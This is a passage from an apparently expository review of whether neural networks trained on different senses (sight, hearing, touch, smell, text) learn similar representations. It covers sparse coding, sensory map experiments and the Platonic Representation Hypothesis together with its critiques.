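The first term is the error in reproducing the patch. The second is a penalty for using coefficients, where λ sets its weight and σ is a scaling constant. One version of *S* is log(1 + *x*²), which makes the penalty smaller when activity is concentrated than when it is spread out. With σ = 1, *S* totals about 1.39 for two coefficients of 1 and about 1.10 for a single coefficient of √2, although the squares add up to 2 in both cases. The program therefore settles on patterns of which any one patch needs only a few, which is called a sparse code.

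Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The vast majority became small, oriented edge detectors. They covered an average of 1.1 octaves of spatial scale and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while simple cells cover about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide.

The program learned edges from the photographs, since nothing in the formula refers to them. When Olshausen and Field replaced the photographs with artificial images composed of scattered single pixels or a few gratings, the same program learned single pixels or gratings, respectively.

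Michael Lewicki found the counterpart in hearing. He used independent component analysis, a related method that looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Only a mixture of natural sounds gave filters that resembled the tuning of auditory nerve fibres, which carry signals from the cochlea in the inner ear. Animal calls alone gave filters that all have the same bandwidth, like those of a Fourier analysis. Environmental sounds alone, such as those of inanimate objects, gave filters that are broader in bandwidth and briefer at higher frequencies. *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech* reports that the sharpness of tuning grows with frequency as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.6 in mammals and 0.7 to 0.8 in the learned filters. *Two stages of bandwidth scaling drives efficient neural coding of natural sounds* finds that filter bandwidth scales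 with frequency in the midbrain as well as the cochlea.

Speech complicates the argument because it may have evolved to suit the ear, as Lewicki suggested. If so, a match between speech and the auditory code doesn't show that speech shaped the code. Artificial networks avoid this problem because the recordings they train on exist before training starts.

These studies used different methods for different senses, which might explain some of the contrast. In 2011, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues ruled this out in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* by running the same five learning algorithms on images, sounds and touch data. To produce the touch data, volunteers in blue latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, which marked the points of contact on the glove. They used the same grips as macaques, in the same proportions.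 The team collected 1,248 grasps, each taking about four minutes.

All five algorithms learned localised edge-like filters from images. From sounds they learned filters for patterns of frequency over time, and from touch they learned patches confined to a single finger, with larger patches on the palm. The same procedure trained a separate model for each sense. Saxe and colleagues chose the best fits to neural data from about 60,000 trained models, which risks overfitting. To check for this, they chose the settings on one sense and tested them on the other two, and the fits were only slightly worse. Some mismatches remained. For example, the hearing models favoured slow changes in loudness, while cells in a cat's auditory cortex favour changes of intermediate speed.

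Kittens raised in goggles that restrict vision to one orientation develop an excess of cells tuned to that orientation, and rats raised with a pulsing tone develop an excess of cells tuned to that tone. The team also reproduced both effects in all five algorithms by training them on similarly altered images and sounds. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) regard such rearing experiments as the strongest evidence that experience matters in visual development, and use them to test three sparse coding models.

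This is good evidence that the input determines the filters. Saxe and colleagues also concluded from it that one kind of learning may operate throughout the primary sensory cortices, and the two claims can both be true. But the evidence covers only the earliest stage of processing. Although an edge filter differs from a frequency filter, later layers built on them could still arrange dogs, cats and trains in the same way.

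### Why a spectrogram is not a picture

Both axes of an image represent distance, while the axes of a spectrogram represent time and frequency. Turning a photograph on its side changes horizontal edges into vertical ones, but they are still edges. In a spectrogram, a steady tone is a horizontal line and a click is a vertical one, so the same rotation would change a tone into a click.

The statistics of a spectrogram also vary along its frequency axis. High-frequency bands fluctuate faster than low-frequency ones, so their values at one moment are worse predictors of their values shortly afterwards. A single sound source occupies many separate places on that axis, whereas an object in a photograph usually occupies one connected region. For example, a voice with its lowest component at 200 hertz has harmonics at 400, 600 and 800 hertz, which are 1, 1.58 and 2 octaves above the lowest.

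In *The topographic unsupervised learning of natural sounds in the auditory cortex* (2012), Terashima and Okada compared correlations in natural images and recorded voices. In strips cut from the images, brightness was correlated only over short distances, up to about 6 degrees in a field of view of about 120. The spectra of the voices also had local correlations, but there were strong correlations too between frequencies exactly an octave apart or in other simple ratios.

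A single model trained on both images and voices places its units on a grid and favours activity concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, so units that tend to be active together end up side by side. For images, these are units that respond to nearby positions in the image, and the resulting map was smooth. For voices, they include units that respond to frequencies an octave apart, and the resulting frequency map was jumbled from one unit to the next, though it kept an overall trend from low to high. Recordings from mice show the same contrast between the visual and auditory cortex.

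The samples were not quite comparable, because the image strips covered a fifteenth of the vertical field of view, while the spectra covered about half of a typical mammal's hearing range. Still, distant pixels usually show different objects, so wider strips probably wouldn't reveal anything like harmonics. This experiment gives the clearest reason in this section to expect a network for hearing to differ from a network for sight.

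### Maps for four senses

*Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, *Science Advances*, April 2026) makes a much broader comparison. Among 182 mammal species, those with a large olfactory system for their brain size tend to have a small neocortex (correlation −0.63) and a large hippocampus (0.46), a structure important for memory. The team suspected this was because smell and memory need one kind of wiring and the other senses need another, so they looked for the difference in artificial networks.

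The team used four networks that had already been trained. ResNet18 was trained on photographs, wav2vec 2.0 on recorded speech, and a third network on pressure readings from a sensor glove as people grasped objects. The fourth, a model of the olfactory system, was trained on simulated odours, each a list of activation values for 50 receptors. For the mapping, the team enlarged this model's input to 4,096 receptors.

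The procedure was the same for each network:

1. Divide the input into small patches. For sight this gave 5,625 squares of 3 by 3 pixels, for touch 1,024 single sensors, for hearing 5,000 frequency channels and for smell 4,096 single receptors.
2. Fill one patch at a time with random values, pass it through the network and record the activations in a chosen layer.
3. Fit a self-organising map to these activations. The map is a sheet of 25 by 25 units with random initial weights. For each set of activations, the algorithm finds the unit that responds most and adjusts it and its neighbours to respond more alike. It does this 100,000 times.
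4. Note which patch each map unit responds to most.

The order score compares the preferred patches of adjacent units. The team averaged the distance between them, divided it by the distance expected in a random map, and reversed the scale so that a smooth map scores near 1 and a random one near 0. The locality score asks whether the patches that activate a unit lie together. It uses Moran's *I*, a standard measure of spatial clustering:

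*I* = (*N*/*W*) · Σ *wᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*xⱼ* − *x̄*) / Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

Here *N* is the number of locations, *x̄* is the mean value, *wᵢⱼ* is larger for locations close together, and *W* is the sum of these weights. For six sensors in a row, with *wᵢⱼ* equal to 1 for adjacent sensors and 0 otherwise, the readings 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 give 0.6. The same readings in the order 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 give −1.

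| Sense | Network | Order of the map | Locality of receptive fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hearing | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Touch | Glove network | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Smell | Olfactory model | 0.11 | 0.00 |

This difference appears even when the networks start without local wiring. The original networks for sight, hearing and touch, unlike the smell network, had local wiring, in which each unit receives input from a small region. This gave them some spatial order before they learned anything. To remove this difference in design, Imam and colleagues trained fully connected networks from scratch, in which every unit could draw on the entire input. Training drove most of the weights to zero. In the networks for sight, hearing and touch, each unit's remaining connections came from small clusters of neighbouring inputs, while in the smell network they were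 scattered. Because the architecture no longer differed, the contrast must come from the data.

In the reverse experiment, the smell network was given local wiring before training. Its performance dropped sharply and its map stayed disordered. Local wiring helps when neighbouring inputs carry related information, but otherwise it only prevents a unit from combining the receptors it needs.

The last part of the argument about brains is a simulation of evolution. Each simulated brain had a region of local wiring, shared by sight, hearing and touch, and a region of scattered wiring, shared by smell and memory. Selection could move only the boundary between the two regions. Selecting for smell also enlarged the memory network, as the anatomy would suggest. But the team had designed the simulation with smell and memory in the same region, so it illustrates their explanation without adding evidence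 about how the senses affect representations.

### Where the line falls

Sight and hearing score almost the same on these measures. Only smell differs clearly, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that each sense leaves its own kind of representation. The disorder found for smell also appears in a network that doesn't process any sense. Imam and colleagues ran the same analysis on the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus that learns relations such as who ranks above whom. Its map was disordered too, and local wiring also harmed the network. The results separate networks by whether their data has a spatial layout.

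The similar scores for sight and hearing also seem inconsistent with the jumbled frequency map that Terashima and Okada obtained. The probes probably explain some of the discrepancy. Imam and colleagues presented one frequency channel at a time, so no probe contained the harmonics that caused the disorder in the earlier study. A test of whether neighbouring frequencies stay together can therefore miss features specific to sound.

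The low score for smell was almost inevitable, because the training data had no spatial order for a map to preserve. Neighbouring pixels are next to each other on a camera's sensor, but receptors 17 and 18 in the simulated odours are adjacent only in a list. Imam and colleagues measured Moran's *I* in the training data and found clear clustering for the other three senses but none for smell.

The order score measures how a representation relates to the layout of the sensors, and two networks can differ completely in this respect even if they represent the same things as alike. Suppose an engineer rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same way. A fully connected network could learn just as well from the scrambled photographs, because it starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. With its weights rearranged to match, its hidden activations would be identical to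 those of a network trained on the intact photographs, so RSA and CKA would both give a perfect score. But the order score, calculated with the scrambled positions, would fall to about zero.

Smell still differs from scrambled sight, because scrambled photographs can be restored by putting correlated pixels back together, whereas receptors with unrelated activations have no correct arrangement to recover. This difference may be less fundamental for real odours, which are probably not entirely like the simulated ones. Real receptors are broadly tuned, and chemically related odours tend to smell alike. *Mapping odorant sensitivities reveals a sparse but structured representation* (Burton, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found structure in the signals that reach the mouse olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. Imam and colleagues acknowledge proposals of a coarse chemical map there,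 but argue that it lacks the fine-grained order of the early maps for sight, touch and hearing. A network trained on recorded receptor responses might therefore score above 0.11 but still well below 0.86.

The self-organising map makes neighbouring units respond alike, and the team fitted it after the networks had finished training. The scores therefore show that the activations for sight, hearing and touch can be laid out smoothly on a sheet, but not that the networks contain such a sheet. *End-to-end topographic auditory models replicate signatures of human auditory cortex* (2025) compares hearing models with and without a built-in map. Its TopoAudio models, trained to classify speech and environmental sounds, had an extra constraint that nearby units develop similar tuning, and they formed smooth maps of frequency. Standard models without the constraint did not, although they classified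 sounds about as accurately and predicted human brain responses equally well.

These objections don't apply to the fully connected controls, which are the best evidence. The controls show that training on data with different spatial statistics produces different wiring from the same starting point. Imam and colleagues infer that a network's organisation depends more on the structure of the stimuli than on the details of training. But this also implies that senses with similar statistics should produce similar organisation, as the scores for sight, hearing and touch suggest.

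### The same events by eye and by ear

The information each sense provides may be another source of difference. *Bridging Ears and Eyes* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models that take in sound or video. The task was to choose, from ten options, what was making the sound in clips from VGGSound, a collection of ten-second videos of everyday sound events. Qwen2-Audio received the soundtrack, Qwen2-VL the silent video, and Qwen2.5-Omni both picture and sound. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2-VL are built on the same language model, Qwen2, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the senses than a difference between unrelated systems would be.

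Across all 286 event classes, Qwen2-Audio was correct 71.9 per cent of the time, Qwen2-VL 88.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-Omni 92.6 per cent. The video model beat the audio model in 226 classes, even though the task was to identify sounds. The audio model did better on events with little to see, such as coughing, sneezing and whistling. The video model did better on sports, and on parrots and flapping wings, which are hard to identify by ear.

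To compare the models with people, the team chose 30 classes based only on the models' results: ten where the two models did about equally well, ten where the sound model did better and ten where the video model did better. A hundred participants then each answered 45 questions.

| Input | Models (per cent correct) | People (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Silent video | 83.9 | 74.1 |
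| Video with sound | 94.4 | 84.2 |

People did better by ear in all ten classes that favoured the audio model, and better by eye in eight of the ten that favoured the video model. If people's results were unrelated to the models', the chance of 18 or more agreements out of 20 would be about 2 in 10,000. The most likely explanation is that the clips contain more evidence for one sense than for the other. But the gap between the senses was larger for the models (11.4 percentage points) than for people (2.2). The audio model also did worse than human listeners in nine of the ten classes where its accuracy was lowest, so the recordings contained information that it did not use.

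Jiang and colleagues then tested how much of the gap was due to training. They had Qwen2-VL label about 149,000 further clips from the silent video. They trained Qwen2-Audio on the sound from these clips, using Qwen2-VL's labels where a separate classifier predicted that the video model was likely to be more accurate, and Qwen2-Audio's own answers for the rest. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 71.9 to 92.6 per cent, higher than Qwen2-VL's. On a separate test set it rose from 69.0 to 89.4 per cent. Some of the gain may come from training on clips from the same collection of videos, but accuracy also rose from 60.0 to 72.3 per cent on AudioSet, another collection.

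The soundtracks had not changed, so a lack of information in the sound cannot explain most of the original shortfall. Training in the other direction raised the video model from 88.5 to 91.4 per cent, which left the two models almost level. Sound and silent video can therefore support nearly equal recognition of the same events. But Jiang and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and two equally accurate models can represent the same events very differently.

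## The case that representations converge whatever the input

A barking dog causes both a pattern of light and a pattern of sound. A network may get better at predicting either pattern by modelling their common cause. If so, the representations in vision and audio networks should grow more alike as the networks improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT generalize this idea, arguing that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives and in different modalities, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

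"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" treats images, sounds and text as partial measurements of events in the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and networks recover more and more of what casts them. The hypothesis claims both that all capable networks come to represent things alike and that their shared representation reflects the statistics of the world. The first claim could be true without the second, for instance if the networks all shared some quirk of design.

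"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that solved more of 19 test tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as similar. The representations of vision and language models also matched more closely on captioned pictures when the language model was better at predicting text, though Gröger and colleagues dispute how much of such convergence is real.

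### Three pressures

The first proposed cause of convergence is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell dogs from trains can rely on size, outline or background. If it must also tell dogs from wolves, count the animals and judge their distance, most of these shortcuts fail. Each added task rules out some representations, so fewer remain. Huh and colleagues treat predicting the next word of a text as a large collection of tasks.

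Greater capacity also makes networks more likely to converge. If there is a best representation, small networks may be unable to compute it and may settle on different approximations, while larger networks are more likely to reach it. They will converge this way only if their training objectives have the same optimum, or nearly so. A survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describes a comparison of vision networks trained with and without labels. Their middle layers were strikingly similar, but their final layers diverged.

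The third pressure is a bias toward simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, even when engineers add no explicit penalty for complexity. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow stronger as networks get larger.

This argument depends heavily on a preference for simple solutions. Theiss and colleagues showed that networks that compute exactly the same function can have almost unrelated geometries, so a shared set of tasks does not guarantee a shared representation. A preference for small weights can remove this variation. The tasks must also depend on the same features of the world. An audio network that identifies speakers and a vision network that reads road signs could each master many tasks while sharing few constraints.

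### The idealized derivation

Huh and colleagues also describe a simplified world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each sensor records every event as exactly one observation, and no two events produce the same observation.

A network in this world learns contrastively, which means that it learns to tell genuine pairs of observations from random ones. Genuine pairs come from nearby moments, and random pairs consist of observations drawn independently. The network turns each observation *a* into a vector *f*(*a*) and uses the inner product of two vectors to judge whether the pair is genuine. The argument then has four steps:

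1. The best possible judgement is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. If a share *p* of all pairs is genuine, this is log [*p* *P*(*a*, *b*) / ((1 − *p*) *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))], where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together.
2. This expression splits into a constant, log [*p*/(1 − *p*)], and the pointwise mutual information, PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]. PMI is positive for observations that occur together more often than chance and negative for those that do so less often.
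3. A perfectly trained network therefore has ⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*, with the same constant *c* for every pair.
4. Because the sensors work one to one, two photographs occur together exactly as often as the two events they show, and so do the two sounds. The table of PMI values, which the authors call a kernel, is the same for every modality.

For example, suppose that barking dogs and ringing doorbells each make up 10 per cent of events. Chance alone would put them together in 1 per cent of pairs. If they actually make up 4 per cent, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39, whether a camera or a microphone records them. The constant does not affect the geometry either, because it cancels from the distances:

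‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)‖² = PMI(*a*, *a*) + PMI(*b*, *b*) − 2 PMI(*a*, *b*)

The image and sound networks would therefore have identical distances between events, so RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap would all give perfect scores.

Not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products, so the authors also prove that suitable vectors exist under certain strict conditions. Different events must never occur together more often than chance, and their PMI values must lie in a narrow band. With a thousand equally common events, the band is only about a hundredth wide, so the vector for dogs can be only slightly closer to the one for doorbells than to the one for trains. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the authors expect that they can be relaxed, since networks can converge without representing the table exactly.

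### Colours in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues illustrate the argument with colour. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs and counted how often different colours occurred together. They computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) from the counts and arranged the colours in three dimensions, with high-PMI pairs close together.

The language test used 20 colour words in short sentences and measured the distances between a language model's representations of them. It covered two models, one trained contrastively and the other trained to fill in missing words. After rotation, reflection and rescaling, the colour layouts from pictures and from words both roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to differences people see as equal.

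The likely reason for the match in pictures is that surfaces change colour gradually, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. This layout came directly from counts, without training a vision network, and the layouts were compared by eye. The result supports the claim that co-occurrence can carry the order of colours, but is weaker evidence about what vision networks learn. The words also depend on sight, because people who see colours wrote the text. The example cannot extend to hearing, since a microphone does not record colour.

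### When the inputs carry different information

No real pair of senses satisfies the one-to-one assumption. A microphone, for example, records the same silence from a parked car and a parked bicycle. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. Networks whose inputs carry fundamentally different information cannot learn the same representation.

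"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests a weaker version of its hypothesis for inputs that share only some of their information. Two networks should then agree only up to a limit set by the shared information and by each network's capacity. In a preliminary test, a language model shortened detailed picture descriptions to various lengths. The representations of vision and language models agreed more closely when the descriptions were longer and so carried more of the picture's information.

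"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also acknowledges that robotics has not shown the same convergence and that systems built for one narrow purpose may never converge. Networks may become alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world, since researchers often try to imitate human abilities and available hardware favours certain designs. The highest neighbour overlap the paper reports between vision and language is 0.16 out of a possible 1, and it leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

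The weaker version of the hypothesis allows representations to depend partly on the sense they are learned from. It predicts that networks for sight and hearing will share what both senses reveal about an event and differ in what only one reveals. The disagreement is then about how much is shared and how much is specific to one sense. The derivation cannot settle this because it assumes that neither sense reveals anything the other does not.

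Some philosophers object to the "Platonic" label. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems share a structure but deny that this reveals a fundamental level of reality. The structure might instead come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the particular environments on Earth that supply all the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes more modestly that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. That claim is enough for comparing the senses, though the paper also warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation.

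### Linear maps between vision and language

Most of the experimental support comes from images and text. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected a frozen vision network to a frozen language model with a single linear layer, and the combination could caption pictures and answer questions about them. Koh and colleagues made a linear connection in the opposite direction in 2023. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites both, along with one result on sound, Ngo and Kim's (2024) finding that audio models roughly align with language models after a linear transformation. These results show that a linear map can make one network's information available to another, but not that the two networks' representations have the same geometry.

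He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, fitted linear maps between the representations of vision and language models on 1,000 captioned photographs and tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. Early vision layers predicted language representations poorly, while later ones did much better. Turning the photographs grey or tilting them by 15 degrees made little difference in the main tests. Removing the background lowered the scores, and removing the foreground objects lowered them more. Scrambling the words of the captions also made them harder to predict from the images. The maps therefore depend more on what a scene contains and how a sentence describes it than on superficial appearance.

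He and colleagues then tested whether agreement follows human judgement, using 1,000 cases in which a person had chosen between two images generated from the same prompt. For every pair of models tested, the preferred images matched the text better than the rejected ones, in both directions of prediction. But people may prefer an image because it is sharper or more attractive, as well as because it fits the words. The scores also describe whole groups of images, so they do not show how often the models would choose the same image as a person.

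In another experiment, averaging the representations of several captions for the same photograph improved their match with the photograph's representation, up to about ten captions. Averaging several images generated for one caption also helped. Averaging gave no benefit when He and colleagues shuffled the image-caption pairs, which suggests that it removes details peculiar to one wording or picture and keeps what the different wordings or pictures have in common.

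### Matching without pairs

To fit a linear map, researchers must know which picture goes with which caption. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to recover the pairing from the distances between representations within each network. For each category, they averaged a vision network's representations of many images and a language model's representations of phrases naming the category. They then looked for the matching between the two sets of averages with the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein mismatch.

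Ten categories allow 3,628,800 assignments, few enough to check them all. Most combinations of models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The vision network DINOv2, which trains on images alone, reached 80 per cent on one set of ten categories and 100 per cent on another. Finding the best assignment matters, because a good one can still be mostly wrong. In one test where the best assignment was entirely correct, a standard search found a good one that was only 38 per cent correct.

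The team also used an algorithm to group unlabelled images into ten clusters and matched the clusters to category names. This classified up to 51.1 per cent of the images correctly without any labelled examples.

Schnaus and colleagues accurately matched some sets of up to about 40 categories, but they used the true pairing to select categories on which the models already agreed. Accuracy fell as the sets grew. CLIP was usually the best vision model on these larger sets, but it had trained on captioned images, so its success is not evidence of convergence between separate senses.

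Some of the agreement may not come from learning. Schnaus and colleagues report that neighbour overlap falls as they shuffle more of the true pairs, even in networks with random weights. An untrained network may represent images of ships and aeroplanes similarly, for example, because both contain large areas of blue. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) make the related point in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that a representation depends on the input as well as the network, so the networks' capacity alone is unlikely to explain why representations agree.

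Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, obtained much more precise matches, but only between text models. Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's from two sets of texts that do not overlap. It trains a second network to detect translated vectors, and learns to produce translations that this network can't detect. It also learns to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve the relations among the vectors.

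For one pair of models with different architectures, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector in 99 per cent of cases. Without translation, the correct vector ranked no better than chance. Translation was less reliable on unfamiliar material such as medical records, where accuracy fell below 10 per cent for some pairs of models but stayed at 100 per cent for two that were already similar. Jha and colleagues limit their strong version of the hypothesis to networks with the same modality and training objective, so their results are not direct evidence that representations from different senses converge.

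### A proof for networks trained on one modality

A later proof does not require sensors to record events one to one. In *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026) assume that a picture and its caption or soundtrack share some content, such as a barking dog, and that each also has its own details, such as the lighting or the choice of words.

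SSL stands for self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels. In the kind they study, a program alters each item, for example by cropping a picture or rephrasing a sentence. The network learns to give the original and the altered copy similar vectors and to give other items different ones. The usual training objective, InfoNCE, minimises the average of

−log [exp(⟨*v*, *v*⁺⟩/τ) / (exp(⟨*v*, *v*⁺⟩/τ) + Σ exp(⟨*v*, *vₖ*⟩/τ))]

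Here *v* is the vector for the original, *v*⁺ is the vector for its altered copy, and each *vₖ* is the vector for another item. All the vectors have length 1, and the constant τ controls how heavily the loss penalises a *vₖ* that is close to *v*. The formula has no term for a second modality.

The proof uses a version of CKA that gives most weight to close neighbours, and it proceeds geometrically:

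1. Treat each network's centred table of similarities as a direction in a very large space. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two networks' directions.
2. Define a third direction from the alterations. Let *J* be how much more likely one piece of content is to appear in an altered copy of another than in a random item. The direction is *J* − 1. It depends only on the common content, so the proof uses the same one for both modalities.
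3. Show that a low loss brings a network's direction close to *J* − 1. Such a network rates altered copies as much more similar than random items, and its similarities otherwise vary little.
4. Combine the two angles. If one network is at an angle θ₁ from *J* − 1 and the other at θ₂, they are at most θ₁ + θ₂ apart, so CKA is at least cos(θ₁ + θ₂).

Two networks that are each within 30 degrees of *J* − 1 must therefore have a CKA of at least 0.5. At 45 degrees each, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The loss must be very low to guarantee a useful angle. With settings in the paper's plotted range (τ = 0.3, a kernel width of 1 and *J* − 1 of length 1), both losses must be below about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Altered copies must then have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 to their originals.

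A companion theorem sets an upper limit on CKA when either network has a high loss, provided that small changes in that network's input cause only limited changes in its output. At the same settings, the limit has no effect until the loss passes about 0.4. A network that gives unrelated vectors to all its inputs, even an item and its altered copies, has a loss of only about 0.36. The theorem therefore mainly concerns networks that do worse than this, such as those trained to separate items from their copies.

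Step 2 is the most questionable part of the argument. It assumes that alterations in both modalities change the common content in the same way and completely replace the other details. Real alterations don't do this. Cropping a photograph of a dog may remove the dog but keep the lighting, while rephrasing the caption usually keeps the dog. For sight and hearing, engineers would need visual and auditory alterations that change the common content in the same way. In the proof, representations also converge partly because training discards whatever is specific to one modality. Varying the colours of a picture, for example, makes a network less sensitive to colour. A network trained to preserve such details might keep more information specific to its sense.

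### Tests on images, text and sound

Mashiah and colleagues first tested the theory on images and text. They trained two vision encoders on photographs and two text encoders on captions, without any information about which caption belonged to which photograph. One encoder of each kind was trained to minimise the loss and the other to maximise it. Neighbour overlap between the vision and text encoders rose only when both minimised the loss, and stayed near chance in the other combinations. It probably helped that the text encoders started from a trained language model and that the photographs and captions covered the same collection of scenes.

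A further comparison used photographs from categories left out of training. A vision encoder trained with alterations agreed better with text encoders than vision encoders trained on category labels did, even when the text encoder had not been trained with alterations.

The team then examined 53 existing encoders: 24 for text, 14 for images and 15 for audio. For the tests with sound, the team used 1,024 15- to 30-second recordings from Clotho and 856 ten-second recordings from AudioCaps, all with captions written by people. The team measured how well each text encoder recognised rephrased captions and how closely its neighbours matched those of each audio encoder, and corrected the scores for chance and for the number of layers.

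| Property of the text encoder | Rank correlation with overlap, Clotho | Rank correlation with overlap, AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Low InfoNCE loss | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Number of parameters | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Amount of training text | −0.19 | −0.22 |

The results for images and text were similar. Overlap correlated with low text loss (0.84 to 0.85) but hardly at all with the size of the text encoder. This counts against capacity as the main cause of convergence, at least when comparing different families of models. Size could still matter within a family.

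The correlations may partly reflect a difference between two groups of text models. Nine of the 24 were trained to produce one useful vector for a whole sentence, and the other 15 to predict the next word. For the second group, the team averaged the word vectors in each sentence, and this average may not capture most of what the models represent about the sentence. The sentence encoders had lower losses and agreed better with the audio encoders, but they differ from the other models in other ways besides their use of alterations.

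The tests on sound also cover only half of the theory, because Mashiah and colleagues measured the loss of the text encoders but not of the audio encoders. Most of the audio encoders were trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of a recording. The researchers did not train an audio encoder to see whether its agreement with text would rise as its loss fell. They also did not compare audio with images, so all their evidence about sound depends on captions written by people who had listened to the recordings.

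## How much structure do networks of different modalities share?

Huh and colleagues found that the representations of vision and language models become more similar as the language models improve, although neighbour overlap reached only 0.16. In 2026, three teams examined whether this increase was real, how fine-grained the similarity is, and how it compares with the similarity between models of the same modality. Nearly all of their evidence comes from comparing images with text rather than with sound.

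### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, they took the best score across all layers, with and without their correction for width and depth. They correlated these scores with the language models' ranking at predicting text.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, raw scores | Correlation, calibrated scores |
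|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA, a variant of CKA, already corrects for much of the inflation caused by width. The link with ability shrinks by roughly half or more for the measures of overall geometry but hardly changes for neighbour overlap.

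Calibration removes most of the evidence that better language models share more of their overall geometry with vision models. But all 204 pairs of vision and language models still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so these figures do not show that their geometries are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods as they become more capable. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relatives in the *Categories*. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because matching geometries guarantee matching neighbours. Gröger and colleagues present their version as a refinement. They do not know why neighbourhoods would converge when the overall geometry does not.

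They also argue that the models place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that weights two items at distance *d* by exp(−*d*²/2σ²), so a small σ limits the comparison to very close items. At σ = 0.1, the calibrated score was about zero.

That setting is probably too strict to detect agreement about distances. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke and colleagues report that pictures in this set have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to their nearest neighbour in the vision network DINOv2. If the vectors have length 1, this is a distance of about 0.63, which gives a weight of about two in a billion. Almost every pair of different items therefore has almost no effect on the measure in either network. At σ = 0.5, where the same neighbour has a weight of about 0.45, the models agreed more than expected by chance. There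 is good evidence that the models share neighbourhoods, but whether they also share local distances is still open.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In a set of 1,024 captioned pictures, an item's nearest neighbour may not be much like it. If a red sports car is the only car in the set, the nearest picture might be of a lorry. If the nearest caption also describes the lorry, the vision and language models agree, but only because the set contains no closer match. In a larger set, the nearest picture might show a car from the same angle, while the nearest caption might belong to another car of the same make. The models would then disagree, although both matches are reasonable.

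Koepke and colleagues tested this with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the same 1,024 items as queries but enlarged the set in which the models look for neighbours, first to a million Wikipedia pictures and then to 15 million pictures from the web. The overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. The lower scores are still far above chance, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the team's filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

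A larger set makes the test harder for any two models, so the comparison needs a same-modality baseline. At *k* = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA had an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 at every set size, and two sizes of DINOv2 had 0.35 to 0.45. Overlap within a modality fell by half at most, while overlap between modalities fell about fiftyfold. The models in each baseline pair were built by the same developers with the same methods, so they set a high baseline. DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained with different methods, overlapped less, but their overlap was also much more stable than that between vision and language.

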